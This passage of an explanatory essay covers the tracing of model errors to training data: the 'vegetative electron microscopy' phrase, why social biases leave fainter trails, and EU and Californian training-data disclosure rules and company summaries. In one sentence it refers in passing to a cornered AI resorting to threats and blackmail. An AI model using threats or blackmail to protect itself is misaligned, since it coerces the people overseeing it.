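Scanning electron microscopy is a scientific technique, but "vegetative electron microscopy" is not. In November 2022, a Russian chemist writing under a pseudonym pointed out the latter phrase in a published paper. Alexander Magazinov, a software engineer who investigates scientific fraud, then found it in several others, most of which had authors from Iran.

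Magazinov also suggested that the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" came from a 1959 article printed in two columns, with "vegetative" in the left column directly opposite "electron microscopy" in the right. Software that read straight across the page would have joined them. He also suggested that an AI model had learned the phrase and repeated it in text that other authors then plagiarised. Retraction Watch's *As a nonsense phrase of shady provenance makes the rounds* presented both suggestions as speculation.

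Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri (2025), in *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, traced the phrase to two papers from the 1950s in *Bacteriological Reviews*, where digitisation had joined the words. They also found an unrelated source in Iranian papers from 2017 and 2019, which use the phrase in English captions and abstracts. This was apparently a mistranslation, because the Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot.

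Snoswell and colleagues tested which models had learned the phrase by entering snippets of the original papers and observing how each model continued them. GPT-3 consistently produced the nonsense phrase, while the earlier models GPT-2 and BERT did not. With GPT-3.5, the phrase was 2.2 times as likely as the next alternative. The error persisted in GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. After comparing what was known about the models' training data, they identified Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, as the most likely route into the training data, because GPT-3 was trained on text from it and GPT-2 and BERT were not.

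The comparison used existing models, so it lacks the controls of a retraining experiment. GPT-3 has more than a hundred times as many weights as GPT-2, and larger models memorise rare text more easily, so a small model trained on Common Crawl might not have produced the phrase either. The comparison also can't show whether the phrase came from the scans or the Iranian papers, because GPT-3 appeared in 2020 and its training data could have included either or both.

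It is even less certain that language models spread the phrase through the scientific literature. The phrase became more common in the 2020s, and by April 2025 Google Scholar listed 22 papers containing it. The increase could have come from authors using AI to write or from authors copying one another.

### Why a bias leaves a fainter trail

Despite these gaps, the investigators narrowed the source of an error in several commercial models to a few candidate papers and one archive. Nobody has traced a social bias nearly as precisely, and a rough calculation shows why.

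Suppose a model trained on the nonsense phrase would produce it in half of all attempts, and a model not trained on it would produce it once in a million. A single occurrence is then 500,000 times as probable if the phrase was in the training data. Suppose also that leaving one website out of a corpus would reduce the share of men among the surgeons in a model's stories from 80% to 79%. A story's surgeon is then only 1.01 times as likely to be a man if the website was included. An investigator would need about 13,000 stories from each of two such models for the difference between them to equal two standard errors. Two commercial models also differ in much more than one website, so even a clear difference between them wouldn't identify that site as the cause.

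Snoswell and colleagues also had comparison models that had probably never encountered the phrase. Investigators have no such models for gender stereotypes, because any corpus big enough to train a large language model contains them. They can only compare models that had more exposure with models that had less.

A distinctive phrase is also easy to look up, because anyone with the corpus could list every page that contains it using the kind of exact search OLMoTrace relies on. No equivalent query finds the text that makes a model assume surgeons are male, or the text that makes a cornered AI resort to threats, so in this respect the blackmail is more like a bias than like the nonsense phrase.

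Even for the phrase, the error is harder to fix than to find. A developer could filter out every page that contains the phrase, but Snoswell and colleagues note that this would also remove legitimate references, including their own article.

### What outsiders can check when the corpus is closed

Snoswell and colleagues could use only what developers had chosen to reveal about their data. Two laws now make some disclosure compulsory. Article 53 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets the format for this summary. California's *Civil Code section 3111*, enacted as AB 2013, requires a "high-level summary" covering 12 items.

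| Subject | European Union | California |
|---|---|---|
| Datasets | Names of public datasets that make up more than 3% of the public data of their type; general descriptions of most others | Sources or owners |
| Websites the developer crawled | The top 10% of domain names by amount of content, with a shorter list for small companies | No separate item |
| Amount of data | One of three broad ranges | Number of data points, which may be a range |
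| Filtering | Measures to respect opt-outs and remove illegal content | Whether the developer cleaned or changed the data, and for what purpose |
| Text written by AI | Which models produced it | Whether the developer used any |
| Individual pages or works | Not required | Not required |

Both rules are in force. The European duty has applied to new models since August 2025, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. California's deadline was January 1, 2026. xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, is challenging the state's law as compelled speech and a threat to its trade secrets. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that a judge refused in March to suspend the law and that an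 appeals court heard the case on November 18.

Large developers were slow to publish the summaries of training content required in Europe. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, searched in January 2026 and found none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. They could assess only five documents, one of which might not have been intended as a summary. The best came from Apertus, an open Swiss project. By August, the AI Accountability Lab had 39 to assess, but its *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* reported that no company had named the specific websites it crawls, although the template calls for them. Anthropic has since published a summary for Claude Opus 5.5.

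OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is a typical example. OpenAI ticks the box for more than 10 trillion tokens of text and names one public dataset, Common Crawl. In the European template's field for domain names, it lists kinds of site, such as "legal and government resources" and "region-specific portals". Its California disclosure, *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111*, covers all its systems in a few paragraphs. The European summary dates the crawled data from about March 2013, while the Californian one gives about 2018 as the start of OpenAI's data collection. These dates may refer to different things, but readers can't tell from the documents.

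These summaries let outsiders rule out some explanations. OpenAI gives August 6, 2026 as the latest date of data collection for GPT-6 Astra, so the model can't have learned a false birthday from a page published after that, although it could still find the page in a web search. According to the European summary, OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra partly on text from GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. Someone tracing an odd habit in the new model would therefore have to consider the older ones, including GPT-5.4 and its references to goblins.

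Tracing a failure to a particular document is much harder, first because of the amount of data. Common Crawl held more than 9.5 petabytes in early 2024, according to the Mozilla Foundation's *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich* (2024). A 10-kilobyte page that gives a false birthday would be about one part in a trillion of that archive. An investigator could search for the page because the archive is public, but OpenAI filtered the text before training, and the summary doesn't show whether the page was kept.

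The European Commission also left the exact mix of sources out of its template to protect trade secrets, and the section on illegal content doesn't cover how developers select data to make a model more capable. An outsider therefore can't tell how often a model trained on a page or what a quality filter removed. A small site with one wrong date would probably fall outside the top 10% of domain names, and even a complete list wouldn't identify which pages were used from a very large site, which could contain millions.

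According to the law firm ECJ, an earlier version of California's bill required a description of each dataset, but legislators replaced this with the high-level summary. Even the earlier version would have required descriptions only of datasets, not of the documents in them.

Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, doubts that finer detail would bring accountability by itself. Disclosures list what a dataset contains but not why the developer chose it or how a crawler decided which pages to fetch. Research on crawlers suggests that their decisions can favour older, well-linked, English-language sites. These omissions matter a great deal for bias, which may come from the balance of the corpus. An investigator tracing a single false statement, however, lacks the contents themselves.

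Some practitioners would be content with information about collections of data. Nguyen, Kortukov and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Practitioner Perspectives On Training Data Attribution Explanations*, interviewed ten people who built or used machine-learning systems in fields such as healthcare and recruitment. None had used training data attribution. One developer thought that a single example in a large dataset was unlikely to be informative, and was more interested in finding relevant collections. The researchers recruited interviewees from their own contacts, and most of the developers built prediction models, not chatbots. A description of sources is useful to a developer who can change the mix of data, but it does little for a person who wants one false statement about themselves corrected.

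The closest the European rules come to letting people find out about a particular source is a recommendation, which companies may decline to follow. If a website is missing from the published list, the Commission encourages companies to tell copyright holders and others with a legitimate interest, on request, whether they scraped it and used protected works from it. A company that agreed could confirm that it had used a site without revealing which pages remained after filtering, or knowing whether any of them had affected a model's answer.
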